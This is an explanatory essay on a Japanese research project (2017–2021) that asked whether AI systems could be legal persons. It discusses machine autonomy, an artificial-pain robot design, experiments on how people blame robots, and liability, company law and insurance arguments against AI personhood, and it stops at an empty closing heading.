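# Legal Electronic Personhood for AI in a "Najimi" Society: A Japanese Research Project and Its Findings, 2017–2021

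## The project and the idea of a "najimi" society

From October 2017 to March 2021, a team of Japanese roboticists and lawyers studied whether the law should ever treat an artificial intelligence as a person. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, led the project, and Tatsuhiko Inatani, a scholar of criminal law at Kyoto University, led its legal work. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded the project. Its title includes the Japanese word najimi, which ordinarily means familiarity, or the way a thing comes to fit in with use. In the project, it means a state in which people and information technology have adapted to each other. The team concluded that AI systems should not become legal persons for now, and proposed changes to liability law instead.

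### Why ask whether a machine could be a person

The question arose from the difficulty of assigning blame for injuries. When a product injures somebody, the law usually looks for a person or firm that ought to have prevented the injury, and makes them pay or, in serious cases, punishes them. Asada argued in *自律性の検討に基づくなじみ社会における人工知能の法的電子人格*, the project's final report, that this method fails for machines that learn. Asada's example is an AI that talks with people while both sides revise the rules of the exchange. Neither the developer nor the user controls everything such a system does, and some bad outcomes will happen however careful they are. If the law still holds them to a duty to prevent every bad outcome, the safe course is not to build the system, so the liability rule restricts development. A court may just as easily excuse both the developer and the user because neither could have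 foreseen the particular act, which leaves the injured person with nobody to claim against.

One conceivable solution is to make the machine itself answerable. The law already has persons that are not human. A company can own a building, sign a contract and go to court in its own name, and its creditors can normally claim its assets but not the shareholders' own. Legal personality is this capacity to hold rights and duties, and it does not imply that the holder thinks or feels. Masao Yanaga, Masato Ohno and colleagues, who studied the legal status of AI in a separate Japanese project from 2018 to 2023, started from what the status involves for a company, which holds rights, commits civil wrongs of its own, pays corporation tax and can be punished for crimes. They then asked whether withholding that status from autonomous AI causes problems, whether another legal device could solve them, and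 what new problems recognition would create, including the question of whether the law can make sense of an AI's "will".

"Electronic personhood" is a new kind of legal personality for AI systems or robots. The best-known version of the idea is in a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status. This status would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not take up the idea. According to Asada's annual report for fiscal 2019, the legal group was already planning to study a Commission report that had again opposed personality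 for AI.

Asada's team wanted to examine the old principle that only human beings belong to the legal community and answer to it, rather than just compare different countries' rules. They used the term "legal beings" for anything that can bear legal responsibility or apply legal norms, and asked whether AI could be included, and on what conditions. This meant working out how existing civil and criminal law would handle an accident involving AI, then deciding whether partial changes would be enough or the law needed a larger revision that might include personhood. The engineers' task was to specify what properties an AI would need for a najimi society to come about.

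### The plan and what became of it

The "Human-Information Technology Ecosystem" (HITE) programme, which JST's institute RISTEX ran from 2016 to 2024, funded the project. HITE aimed to identify social problems that information technology might cause before they arose, and to feed the findings back to engineers and lawmakers. In 2017 it received 55 proposals for full projects and accepted six. Asada's was the most expensive, with direct costs of 51.279 million yen, according to the cost table in Jiro Kokuryo's (2023) *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料*, HITE's report for its own final evaluation. HITE also encouraged the team to work with two other projects from the same round. In one, the philosopher Kazuya Matsuura examined the concept of responsibility for autonomous machines. In the other, Takako Yoshida studied who people think is acting once a person and a system have psychologically grown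 used to each other.

JST's *Legal being*, the public outline in English, compares an autonomous system to a child trying to become independent of its parents. The team originally planned to distinguish three stages of autonomy, according to how far a system can set its own objectives and rewrite its own programs, and how complex its calculations are. For each stage, the lawyers would look for a suitable legal device, drawing on the doctrine of legal personality and the history of the concept of the person, or *persona*. They would then propose legal provisions for the najimi society with the help of mock trials involving an android.

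A fourth group, led by the legal scholar Konatsu Nishigai of Tokyo Metropolitan University, was responsible for the history of legal personality and the conditions for it. Its members worked with classicists on *persona* in Greek and Roman comedy and tragedy, hoping to loosen the rigid division between mind and matter that modern thought inherited from Descartes. They also studied Roman slavery and the Roman treatment of animals, and found that several kinds of *persona* had existed side by side. Asada's annual report for fiscal 2018 presents this variety as a good match for the najimi idea. The group held a seminar in Oxford on the legal personality of robots and machines on 8 August 2018 and dissolved on 31 August.

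After this change of staff, Inatani's group took over the question and brought in specialists in Roman and constitutional law. The history was no longer a separate study but was used as material for the work on liability. The three groups that continued to the end of the project were Asada's, on autonomy; Yuji Kawai's at Osaka, which built robot experiments and measured how people responded; and Inatani's, on legal liability.

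Asada does not mention the mock trials in the annual reports for fiscal 2018 and 2019 or in the final report, and gives no reason for the omission. The team filmed fictional accidents involving a conversational robot, a self-driving car and a power-assist suit. In 2018 it also held three public events at which visitors watched a robot cause an accident and considered who was responsible. The visitors' role was a little like a jury's, but Asada does not say whether the films were meant to replace the trials. By the final report, the three stages of autonomy had also become just a general hypothesis that autonomy comes in degrees and that responsibility has corresponding levels.

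JST's *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2021), the funder's evaluation, praises the team for adapting when members left, but finds the fit between its themes rather weak in places. The evaluators suspected that this was partly due to how the team wrote up its results. The range of subjects is probably another reason, since a design for a robot that feels pain, a laboratory game and a reform of corporate prosecution do not obviously belong to one inquiry. Najimi was the idea that might have connected them.

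### What najimi means

HITE's stated aim was a society in which information technology and people had reached najimi, but it deliberately began without defining that state. Kokuryo, who supervised the programme, explains that people and society change along with technology, so existing laws, norms and prejudices about what counts as a good fit were themselves a matter for research. A programme that fixed one ideal society in advance and derived its problems from it would never question that ideal. Several HITE projects, by contrast, challenged the managers' initial assumptions that humans could control AI and that designers could keep people at the centre. They objected that a learning system continues to develop after its makers release it, and that nobody can control it completely.

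HITE asked every applicant to define najimi, and asked again when each project ended. The answers are confidential, but Kokuryo reports that the teams on about a third of the finished projects described najimi as a dynamic balance. HITE's advisers tended toward the same view. One found najimi "rather precarious", a state only just in balance that people have to keep maintaining.

Other interpretations were calmer. Fumio Shimpo's parallel project at Keio University (November 2016 to March 2020) described the goal in JST's *Trans-disciplinary Research Project on Co-designing Social Systems (Law, Economics and Management)* as a culture that avoids foreseeable problems and reflects the values people want. Kokuryo was also a professor at Keio.

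HITE settled on its own definition of najimi only in December 2023, after Asada's project had ended. First, in a state of najimi, technical development and the improvement of people's well-being go forward together as a matter of course. Second, where technology conflicts with the kind of society people want to build, they can resolve the conflict, or at least have what they need to resolve it. The definition does not use the word "balance". The idea of upkeep comes from the advisers and the projects, but it is compatible with the second part of the definition, which a society full of conflict can satisfy if it has the means to resolve those conflicts. A new technology can also upset a najimi that people had already reached. The advisers gave the examples of mRNA vaccines and generative AI, which people had to live with while still working out what they thought of them. The English version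 that HITE used in 2019, "a familiar relationship between information technology and humanity", omits most of this, and Kokuryo concedes that it sounds more static than the Japanese.

At the meeting that prepared HITE's closing report, somebody remarked that najimi might be close to "AI alignment", the field of research that tries to make AI systems conform to human goals, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo's report records the remark but adds that alignment is a technical problem in AI design, and that its deep connection with najimi needs more discussion. The two seem only partly alike, because alignment adjusts the machine to human purposes, while najimi may also require people, their habits and their laws to change. For example, a self-driving car could do exactly what its makers and passengers want in a country whose criminal law doesn't deal sensibly with the few crashes the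 car will statistically have. Asada's project worked on problems of this kind.

### Does familiarity make a person?

Familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood, although a title that pairs personhood with najimi could suggest that a machine earns some legal standing once people have grown used to it. A shell company has full legal personality even if nobody has ever dealt with it. Roman slaves remained property even though they lived in their owners' households, cooked their food and taught their children.

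Asada's own reasoning does not rest on najimi either, but on the robot's capacities. In the final report's working hypothesis, a robot with a sense of pain comes to feel the pain of others, then learns to act morally, then acquires a sense of ethics, and only then does its standing as a legal agent come up for discussion. Those capacities would enrich najimi, which is also the setting in which the legal question becomes urgent, because people who live among autonomous machines will sometimes be hurt by them and will want to know who is responsible.

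Najimi may also change what we mean by a person. In a three-way discussion that HITE arranged, Inatani, Matsuura and Yoshida traced the limits of criminal law to modern Western philosophy, which pictures a human being as controlling objects through free will while remaining unaffected by the surroundings. That picture fits poorly when a driver and a partly automated car steer together. This argument could easily be extended to the claim that Japanese thought separates subject from object less firmly and so offers a better starting point for law. Kokuryo came close to making that claim in 2018, when HITE was looking for British partners, by recommending najimi as a Japanese way of thinking that treats people and technology as living together rather than as opponents.

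The legal argument does not depend on the cultural claim, however. JST's report on Inatani's successor project holds that people and technology always shape each other, everywhere, and draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour and on experimental psychology to support this. On this account, najimi adds to this fact the norm that people must keep examining how they and technology shape each other. If they stop, they will either let technology shape them in whatever way it happens to, or reject new technology because they have mistaken an accidental way of living for the proper one.

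The cultural claim is also in doubt. In his talk *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), Makoto Kureha (2021) criticised a popular version of it known as "techno-animism". Kureha, a philosopher at Osaka University, had lectured to Asada's team in 2018. He doubts all of the techno-animists' claims: that the Japanese see a soul in artefacts and feel friendly towards them, that this attitude comes from a traditional view of nature with roots in Shinto and Buddhism, and that it makes a better basis than Western attitudes for a society shared with robots.

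Surveys mostly contradict the idea that the Japanese are especially friendly toward robots. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) compared attitudes to robots in seven countries and found the Japanese less positive than expected and Americans the most positive. MacDorman and colleagues (2009) tested university staff in Japan and the United States. The Japanese staff gave warmer answers on a questionnaire, but a test of unconscious associations showed no difference between the two groups. On the traditional love of nature, Kureha cites historians who describe two great waves of deforestation in Japan before industrialization. They attribute the forests' recovery more to felling limits and planting than to a love of nature.

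The supposed advantages of techno-animism are also weak. People who see life in a robot may still mistreat it. Nomura and colleagues (2016) found that children who abused a robot often thought of it as humanlike and went ahead out of curiosity or for fun. Praising techno-animism as a national gift can also hide things that deserve criticism. Kureha cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson on the city of Nanto, which in 2011 issued a robot seal named Paro a family register, the document that records Japanese citizens by household. Robertson objects that such gestures reveal a habit of privileging Japanese descent where Western countries privilege being human.

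This evidence weakens Kokuryo's way of recommending najimi abroad, but it doesn't affect HITE's definition, which mentions neither souls nor Japan. The surveys measure attitudes, so they could not settle whether a philosophical tradition distinguishes subject from object differently. Even if it does, Japanese criminal law is based on the modern Western view that Inatani and the others criticised, and a looser philosophical tradition would not change that law.

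Kureha allows one exception. Nomura and colleagues (2007) asked students in Japan, South Korea and the United States what they assumed robots could do. The Japanese students assumed robots had more autonomy and more capacity for emotion than the other students did.

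## Machine autonomy, and how people blame robots

The project studied both how much autonomy robots have and how much people see in them. Asada's group asked what autonomy in a machine would consist of and how engineers might build it. Kawai's group measured whom people blame when a robot lets them down. Asada connects the two lines of work by hypothesizing that responsibility rises with autonomy, but Kawai's results support this less strongly than Asada claims.

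### The three stages

The original plan ranked AI systems in three stages by choice of objectives, self-modification and complexity. According to JST's outline, this might matter because such systems may act in ways their designer did not expect, and so appear to have some autonomy. In the annual report for fiscal 2019 and the final report, Asada does not specify where one stage ends and the next begins.

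It would have been hard to do, because a system can rank high on one of the three measures and low on another. A chess program does calculations that no human could follow, but its objective never changes. A thermostat that learns a household's routine alters its own settings with very little calculation. The measures also matter to lawyers for different reasons, which a single three-step scale hides. Complexity and self-modification make a system hard to predict, and negligence covers only harm that a person could have foreseen and failed to take reasonable care to avoid. If a system chose its own objectives, there might also be harmful acts that neither the designer nor the user had decided on.

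### The argument from free will

Some scholars hold that only human beings are autonomous. A robot, they point out, does not produce and maintain itself as an organism does. It has no representation of itself either, and no conviction that it is the one deciding. JST's 2021 overview of robotics contains the fullest version of Asada's answer, which is mostly about people:

1. Findings in neuroscience suggest that free will is a fancy. Various processes in the brain produce an action, and consciousness only makes the story consistent afterwards.
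2. Human beings therefore do not have autonomy in a pure form.
3. The difference between humans and machines is then one of degree.
4. So nobody can deny, as a matter of principle, that a machine could be autonomous.

Asada separately addresses the biological objection that machines are not autonomous because they lack autopoiesis. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined this term in the early 1970s for the way living things continually produce themselves and their own boundary. Asada replies that Maturana and Varela simulated a self-producing cell on a computer, and that the biological requirement is less strict for social systems than for single bodies. The simulation shows that a program can reproduce the pattern, but not that an actual robot has the property. It is also not obvious that responsibility should depend on self-production, since bacteria produce themselves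 and people don't blame them for infections.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Asada relies partly on the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, who notes that automatic, unconscious processes precede the actions people experience as voluntary, whereas criminal law assumes that such actions begin with a conscious intention. Even so, consciousness may play a role earlier, since by Asada's own account people first learn an action consciously and it becomes unconscious only with enough practice. An experienced driver may start to brake before being aware of any danger, but only because of a habit the driver acquired by paying attention.

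Compatibilists, philosophers who think people can be responsible even if all their actions have prior causes, could accept the neuroscience and still reject the argument. Many of them think responsibility depends on whether a person can recognise reasons and act on them. A driver texting at the wheel, for example, would put the phone away if a police car drew alongside. On this view, that ability to respond to a reason is enough for blame, whatever happened in the driver's brain half a second earlier. People can then be responsible without uncaused choice, so the first premise no longer supports the argument's conclusion.

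Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply a related idea to machines. Drawing on deontological ethics, which bases morality on duty, they treat ethics as a constraint internal to autonomy. They reject the common picture of an autonomous agent as one that sets its own agenda free from all outside constraints, including ethical ones. Their standard does not exclude machines in principle, so someone who accepts it could still agree with Asada's conclusion. That person would want to see what a machine can do, and would not count doubts about human free will in the machine's favour.

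The legal question may not depend on this argument, because a legal system can decide who pays without first deciding who was free. In the November 2017 discussion in RISTEX's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, Matsuura pointed out that not everyone has based blame on the idea that a person could have acted otherwise. Matsuura gave the example of the ancient master who had to pay for a slave's crime because the master had failed to manage the slave properly.

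The fourth step also does not follow directly from the third. Even if autonomy comes in degrees, some things have none, and the law often draws a sharp line across a continuum, as it does with the age of majority. Haggard gives the example of English law, which recognises that long-term abuse can reduce a person's control over their actions. Courts can take account of such cases and still keep the distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts.

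Finally, the word "autonomy" may change meaning in the course of an argument. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguish its descriptive use in engineering from its normative use for human beings. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineering sense because nobody steers it. When doctors respect a patient's autonomy, they recognise the patient's right to decide. A robot could be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without being any closer to having rights or duties.

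I think these objections leave a more modest claim standing, which doesn't require free will to be an illusion. Asada (2020), in *Rethinking Autonomy of Humans and Robots*, accepts that machines lack a concept of self and so only look as if they act autonomously, but proposes designing something closer to human autonomy and using the attempt to rethink human ethics. In the final report, Asada adds that strictly applying the biological definition makes it easy to deny machines autonomy, but that this just stops the discussion. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, similarly calls the either-or understanding of autonomy "largely useless", and is more interested in how these systems change people's relations to the world and to each other.

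### From pain to ethics

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, Asada (2019) proposed a design for a more autonomous robot that would start with pain and develop in five steps, somewhat as a child does. Asada considered the deep learning of the time unlikely to lead to a conscious machine, because it linked sensory data to labels but had little connection with a body that moves and deals with other people.

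First, engineers build a pain circuit into the robot. In the human body, pain and ordinary touch have separate nerve pathways. The pain pathways carry information about where the pain is, how strong it is and what it is like, and also about its unpleasantness and the urge to do something about it. Ordinary touch can also damp the pain signal in the spinal cord, which is why rubbing a bruise helps. A robot with a circuit like this would remember what a painful situation looked like and learn to avoid it or to relieve the pain.

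The robot then comes to feel the pain of others through an artificial mirror-neuron system. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. In 2011, Yukie Nagai, Kawai and Asada proposed a model of how such a system might arise. At first, the model's infant robot sees too poorly to distinguish its own movements from other people's. It learns the difference as its vision improves, but it keeps the early connections between seeing a movement and making it, so watching somebody else move still activates its own motor system.

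In the third step, empathy grows from catching another's emotion to sharing it, then understanding it, and eventually to sympathy and compassion. As this happens, the robot has to become better at telling itself apart from others. A first form of morality appears when the robot sees somebody in pain, recalls a similar experience of its own and acts to help. A sense of ethics comes last and raises the question of legal agency. Asada's *Artificial Pain*, a symposium version of the same argument, made a legal system for robots and AI a separate final step.

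Asada and colleagues built a soft touch sensor. It has four spiral coils on a flexible circuit board, beneath a cylinder of silicone rubber that contains a disc filled with iron particles. Pressure moves the disc, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. The researchers rubbed it with a finger and then struck it with a hammer. The hammer blow produced a sharper waveform, so the two were easy to tell apart.

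The sensor is a useful component, but it detects hard contact rather than pain. A slow crushing force could injure a hand without producing a sharp waveform, and a burn can occur without any force. The sensor also supplies only the first kind of information that the pain pathways carry. Asada's list of open technical problems begins with connecting that information to the unpleasantness of pain and the urge to escape it. If a robot solved this problem by pulling its hand away and avoiding hammers in future, it would still be unclear whether it felt pain. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin had already given a robot pain-like reflexes to make it safer to work beside.

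The later steps are even more speculative. According to JST's overview, Asada's group had a computational model for the second step but only concepts from the third onwards. In the 2019 paper, Asada described the part about moral behaviour as "now a story of fantasy".

Empathy is also not enough for morality, since someone who reads other people's pain well may use that skill to hurt them. Asada worries that a robot that learned morality from shared pain might acquire only what the psychologist Joshua Greene calls the automatic mode of moral judgement, which is fast and suits life within one's own group. It might not acquire the manual mode, which people use to reason their way to agreement with outsiders. Asada suggests giving the robot a wider range of social experience, or letting it draw on knowledge from the internet for manual reasoning.

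By the final report, Asada had concluded that engineers could achieve autonomy, empathy and moral learning separately, within limits, but that combining them would need breakthroughs in the design of both body and brain. Asada considered a robot with a sense of ethics too remote for a realistic discussion of its legal standing, thought it more productive to ask how the law should treat machines built with existing AI, and left that question to the lawyers. The pain model was meant to lead up to legal agency, but the project's legal conclusions did not depend on it.

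### Blame in a rigged game

People may treat a robot as responsible regardless of what goes on inside it. In the 2017 discussion, Matsuura preferred to ask when ordinary people would regard an AI as having autonomy and intelligence like their own, rather than to define autonomy. Tomohito Miyake, Kawai and colleagues took this kind of approach in an experiment they presented in 2019.

Participants repeatedly played a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma with a robot. In the standard version, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each player does better by betraying, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated. The researchers controlled the robot's moves so that the game would fail and cost the participants money. They then asked participants how far the cause of the failure, and the responsibility for it, lay with themselves or with the robot.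 Participants also rated the robot's mind on agency (the ability to act autonomously) and experience (the ability to feel).

Participants who saw more agency in the robot regarded it less as the cause of the failure, while those who saw more feeling in it held it more responsible. According to Asada's annual report for fiscal 2019, the amount of money lost did not correlate with how responsible participants held the robot. The pattern differed when the partner was a human or a computer, so Asada considers it specific to robots.

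Asada's explanation is that people who face a capable robot suspect that they made the mistake themselves. A robot that seems to have feelings and still acts selfishly may strike them as more blameworthy, much as a person would. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The researchers measured how much mind participants saw in the robot, and nothing in Asada's account suggests that they varied it, for example by giving some participants a more expressive robot. Asada writes that mind perception "influences" blame, but blame could instead influence mind perception. Someone who already felt at fault might therefore rate the robot as more competent.

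The results also fit poorly with Asada's hypothesis that more autonomy brings more responsibility. Higher scores on agency, the scale closest to autonomy, went with less blame as a cause. Responsibility rose with scores for feeling instead. If anything, this suggests that a company could make its robot look more blameworthy by giving it a sad face, so such judgments are not a sound basis for a liability rule.

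I would not put much weight on the finding about losses either. People can lose only a limited amount in a laboratory game, so the finding is little evidence of how they would react to a death. Asada's reports also give neither the number of participants nor the size of the correlations, so it is hard to judge how strong the effects were, or whether the study was large enough to detect a modest effect of the amount lost. Asada does warn that the results may depend on the task.

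Another limitation is that the questionnaire let participants blame only themselves or the robot, although the researchers had arranged the failure. After a real accident, the injured person can also blame the manufacturer.

### Blame in filmed accidents

The accident films also included the manufacturer. Kawai's group made them with the lawyers, Matsuura's and Yoshida's projects, and science communicators from Miraikan, the national museum of emerging science in Tokyo.

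The power-assist suit is perhaps the most interesting of the three invented cases. In the 2017 discussion, Yoshida had said that under certain conditions, wearers of such a device gradually come to feel that it is part of their body and that nobody else is controlling the movement. They may then accept blame for something the machine did, or blame the machine for something they did, and an observer can hardly tell whether the wearer or the machine caused the action.

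About 50 people attended each of the three public events in 2018: one for high-school students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology's open campus on 10 August, a trial session at the Miraikan science museum on 21 August, and the main Miraikan session on 14 October. Visitors at both Miraikan sessions filled in a questionnaire after the film, and in October the researchers explained the issues only after the visitors had answered. Science museum visitors are not typical of the public, and the team followed these sessions with what Asada describes as a large online survey.

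Respondents held the robot less responsible than either its user or its maker. Those who blamed the user tended to say the user had trusted the AI too much, while those who blamed the maker said the maker should have foreseen and prevented the danger. Others thought it wrong to put too much blame on either. Asada concludes that the public might not readily accept making a robot or an AI legally responsible for an accident.

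That reading is reasonable but should be held cautiously. Asada reports the ranking without the number of online respondents or their average scores, so the size of the gap between robot and maker is unknown. The respondents were also judging the robots they could imagine at the time, in a country where the law already places responsibility on people and companies. Their answers may partly reflect that law, in which case using them to justify it would be circular. The survey also asked only about responsibility for particular accidents. Someone who assigns a robot little moral blame might still accept legal personality for it as a practical device, as people already do for companies.

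Asada acknowledges that three invented accidents cannot represent the range of real ones. Viewers of a film know what happened, whereas the facts of a real crash are often disputed. Asada also expected attitudes to differ by culture and generation, and the team had begun working with Phillip Morgan's group at Cardiff University to compare Japanese and British attitudes to self-driving cars.

The answers about manufacturers were more directly useful to the lawyers. Respondents were more inclined to want a manufacturer to apologise and explain what had gone wrong than to want it punished.

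## Should an AI system be a legal person?

People who reject AI personhood often argue that machines lack some essential ingredient, such as a soul, consciousness, intentions, feelings, a sense of good and evil, or free will. The American law professor Lawrence Solum answered them in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), long before the question could be tested on a real program. He imagined someone asking a court to appoint an AI as a trustee, who manages property for another person's benefit. The judge would then have to ask what practical difference the missing ingredient would make. Solum hypothesized that only some of the philosophical objections make such a difference, and that only those should count.

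One of those objections is the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers make sense to people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Whether an AI trustee understands its work matters less to a beneficiary than it may to a philosopher of mind, provided the trustee pays the school fees on time and keeps proper accounts.

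Nakagawa (2025), in *AIの法的人格* ("The Legal Personality of AI"), summarises Solum's conclusion that if an AI behaves as though it has the supposedly missing qualities, critics have no concrete grounds for denying that it has them. Solum also answered the worry that punishing something that feels no pain would not satisfy its victims. He noted that criminal law already punishes companies, which feel no pain either.

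This reply works better for the trustee than for Solum's other scenario, in which an AI claims individual rights under the US Constitution. Those rights would exist at least partly for the machine's own sake, so it is hard to ignore whether the machine feels anything. Behaviour is also weaker evidence than it was in 1992, because developers now train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, and a program may describe grief movingly just by imitation.

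There is also a practical case for personhood. If a robot held money in its own name, an injured person could sue it even if neither the maker nor the user had been careless. An insurer could write a policy for the robot. Owners would know the most they could lose, so they might be more willing to use a valuable but unpredictable machine. The robot would not need to conduct its own affairs. Chopra and White point out in their work on artificial agents that companies and children are legal persons even though they may need others to act for them.

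### The emperor and the slave

Inatani's group examined this case by asking what legal personality has meant for human beings. Takeshi Sasaki and Yu Awatsuji advised it on Roman law, and Shohei Eto on constitutional law. The lawyers met with each other and with the engineers, and exchanged views with researchers abroad. Asada names two of their test cases, the Japanese emperor's standing as a holder of constitutional rights and the position of slaves in Roman law, but does not say what they learned from either.

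The emperor is a human being but lacks several rights that other Japanese people have. The emperor cannot vote, needs a council's approval to marry, and has no general right to resign. Akihito could abdicate in 2019 only because parliament had passed a special law. Some constitutional scholars hold that the emperor has human rights, with whatever exceptions the hereditary office requires. Others think the office lies outside the system of equal rights. On either view, being human does not guarantee every legal right, and the law can grant some rights without the others.

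A person can also own things without having a legal duty to answer for harm. Japan's emperor can have private property, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that civil courts have no jurisdiction over the emperor because the emperor is the symbol of the state. Anyone who designs a legal status for robots would therefore have to provide explicitly for lawsuits.

Roman slavery shows the reverse separation, because slaves could act as agents and change other people's legal positions without being persons in law. Whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master, but many slaves ran shops and made deals. If a master let a slave manage a fund called the *peculium*, creditors could sue the master up to roughly the value of that fund, which was a form of limited liability. If the master had ordered the deal or put the slave in charge of the business, the master could be liable for the full amount.

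The comparison is limited because slaves often had reason to make the fund grow, since masters sometimes let them buy their freedom with it. A delivery robot with a bank balance has no such motive, so the money can encourage care only in the people who would have to replace it. Roman law also denied slaves personhood even though they could reason, suffer and keep a promise, a precedent that should worry anyone who wants the law to decide afresh who counts as a person.

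### Persons by birth

That worry led to the group's first finding. Under the Japanese Civil Code, human beings become legal persons at birth, with no further test. Asada warns that if lawmakers defined the essence of personhood in order to test whether an AI has it, some human beings might fall outside the existing protection of human rights. Newborn babies and people in comas cannot plan or follow a rule, so a test demanding enough to exclude today's software would probably exclude them too.

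Lawmakers could avoid this result by making the test an additional route to personhood. Everyone born human would be a person, and so would any machine that passed. No human would lose any legal status. A political danger would remain, because once a statute grants personhood on the basis of reasoning or self-awareness, people may start to argue that humans with less of it deserve less protection. This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how people would use the statute, and lawmakers could write safeguards against it.

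A separate, limited status avoids the problem more completely. Companies become persons by registration, without anyone examining their essence, and this has not made the personhood of babies less secure. Nakagawa describes several such proposals. In 2018 Ugo Pagallo rejected full personhood for robots but favoured legal experiments with limited forms, modelled on the special zones that Japan has had since 2003. Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Giovanni Sartor discuss a view on which a single legal capacity is enough to make something a person for that purpose, so an AI could be a person only for trading shares.

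However, courts can extend a limited legal status. In 1970 the Japanese Supreme Court held that constitutional rights apply to companies as far as the nature of each right allows, and that companies may make political donations. Lawmakers who created a robot status only for paying damages could not be sure that courts would limit it to that purpose. Still, the argument from birth mainly counts against basing personhood on having the right kind of mind. It is a weak objection to a registered status like a company's, where the obvious question is why a new status is needed.

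### What company law can already do

The group's second finding was that nobody needs an AI system to be a legal person. According to Asada, existing corporate personality can handle the problems of monetary compensation and agency that AI raises, so a new system would add little. A company can own the robot, hold money to pay for accidents, buy insurance and sign the contracts that the robot's software arranges.

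This finding is persuasive on compensation and agency, but those are not the only legal questions. Yanaga and colleagues also considered tax, where it is difficult to balance the revenue that governments lose when AI replaces workers against the wish to encourage the use of AI. The example doesn't refute the finding, since a government could tax the companies that use AI, but it shows that the finding needs to be checked separately for each branch of law.

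Existing company law in Japan handles AI partly by requiring companies to have a human in charge. Only human beings can be directors of an ordinary stock company. A company can manage a limited liability company, but it must name a human being to carry out the work.

Argentina's government tried to loosen that requirement. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would add new legal forms linked to AI, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The original bill recognised organisations that run wholly or partly by themselves on shared digital ledgers, and let companies use AI to make administrative decisions. After criticism, the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced a change in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new text would require a responsible human or legal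 person, which would rule out a company with no human participation.

The wording may leave a gap, because if the responsible "person" can be another company, somebody still has to check that the chain ends with a human being. Experts whom the news agency EFE consulted for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) were still hostile in late September, and called the plan "a laboratory of artificial impunity". EFE also described the bill as giving AI legal personality. The draft in Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) is narrower, since it defines a company as one or more persons who commit themselves to contributing to it. The company would be the legal person, and the AI would run it.

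Whether the robot is a legal person or only manages one may not matter much to a victim. The practical question in either case is how much money there is to claim.

### Hiding behind a robot

The third finding was that people could abuse AI personhood to escape liability. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and causes 30 million yen of harm (an invented figure), and there is no insurance yet.

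| Who is liable | Money available | Victim recovers | Victim's loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The robot, as a legal person | 5 million yen | 5 million yen | 25 million yen |
| A subsidiary that owns only this robot | 5 million yen | 5 million yen | 25 million yen |
| A subsidiary that owns ten such robots | 50 million yen | 30 million yen | none |
| The maker, if solvent | over 30 million yen | 30 million yen | none |

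A subsidiary that owns a single robot shields its parent company from liability just as well as a robot with legal personhood would, so the risk of abuse is not unique to AI personhood. But company law already has remedies. Since 1969, the Japanese Supreme Court has allowed courts to disregard a company's separate personality when the company is a mere shell or somebody is abusing it. Directors can also be personally liable to outsiders for gross negligence. A new legal status for robots would have no such rules until lawmakers or judges made them.

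The maker's row also overstates what a victim can expect from the maker, because the victim has to win the case first. A guaranteed 5 million yen is worth as much on average as a one-in-six chance of 30 million, so if fault were very hard to prove, the victim might do better claiming against the robot. But personhood need not replace the claim against the maker. It hurts victims when it protects people who would otherwise have had to pay, and the promise of that protection is a large part of its appeal to owners.

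The law could require every robot to hold 30 million yen, but compulsory capital may fail because creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so owners can split one business into many thinly funded entities. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this argument in a paper whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduces and recommends in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. The table shows the effect on a small scale. Ten robots have 50 million yen between them, but the victim can reach all of it only if the robots belong to the same company.

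Insurance does more for the pedestrian. Japan already requires it for cars, which are not legal persons, with cover of up to 30 million yen for a death. A lawmaker could impose the same duty on the owners of delivery robots. But robots that run on the same model are harder to insure, because they can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of causing 30 million yen of harm. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or 300 million yen, and can set its premiums accordingly. If the 1% is instead the chance of one defect that makes all 1,000 fail in the same year, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer would owe 30 billion yen in the year the defect occurred.

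Zucca concludes that ordinary solvency rules can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures almost entirely unrewarded. Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. If a shared defect has a one-in-500 chance of appearing each year, an insurer can meet that standard without holding any capital against it, so a developer who halves the chance does not reduce the capital anyone must hold.

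Zucca thinks limited liability for AI could work if the law added up liability across all the entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital for that liability, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These conditions are demanding. Developers would take efficient care only if they bore nearly all the losses that businesses using their models could not pay. By comparison, banks that package and sell loans must usually keep at least 5% of the risk. Capital and insurance can therefore answer the abuse argument only as part of a much larger reform, most of which would be useful without personhood.

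### The verdict

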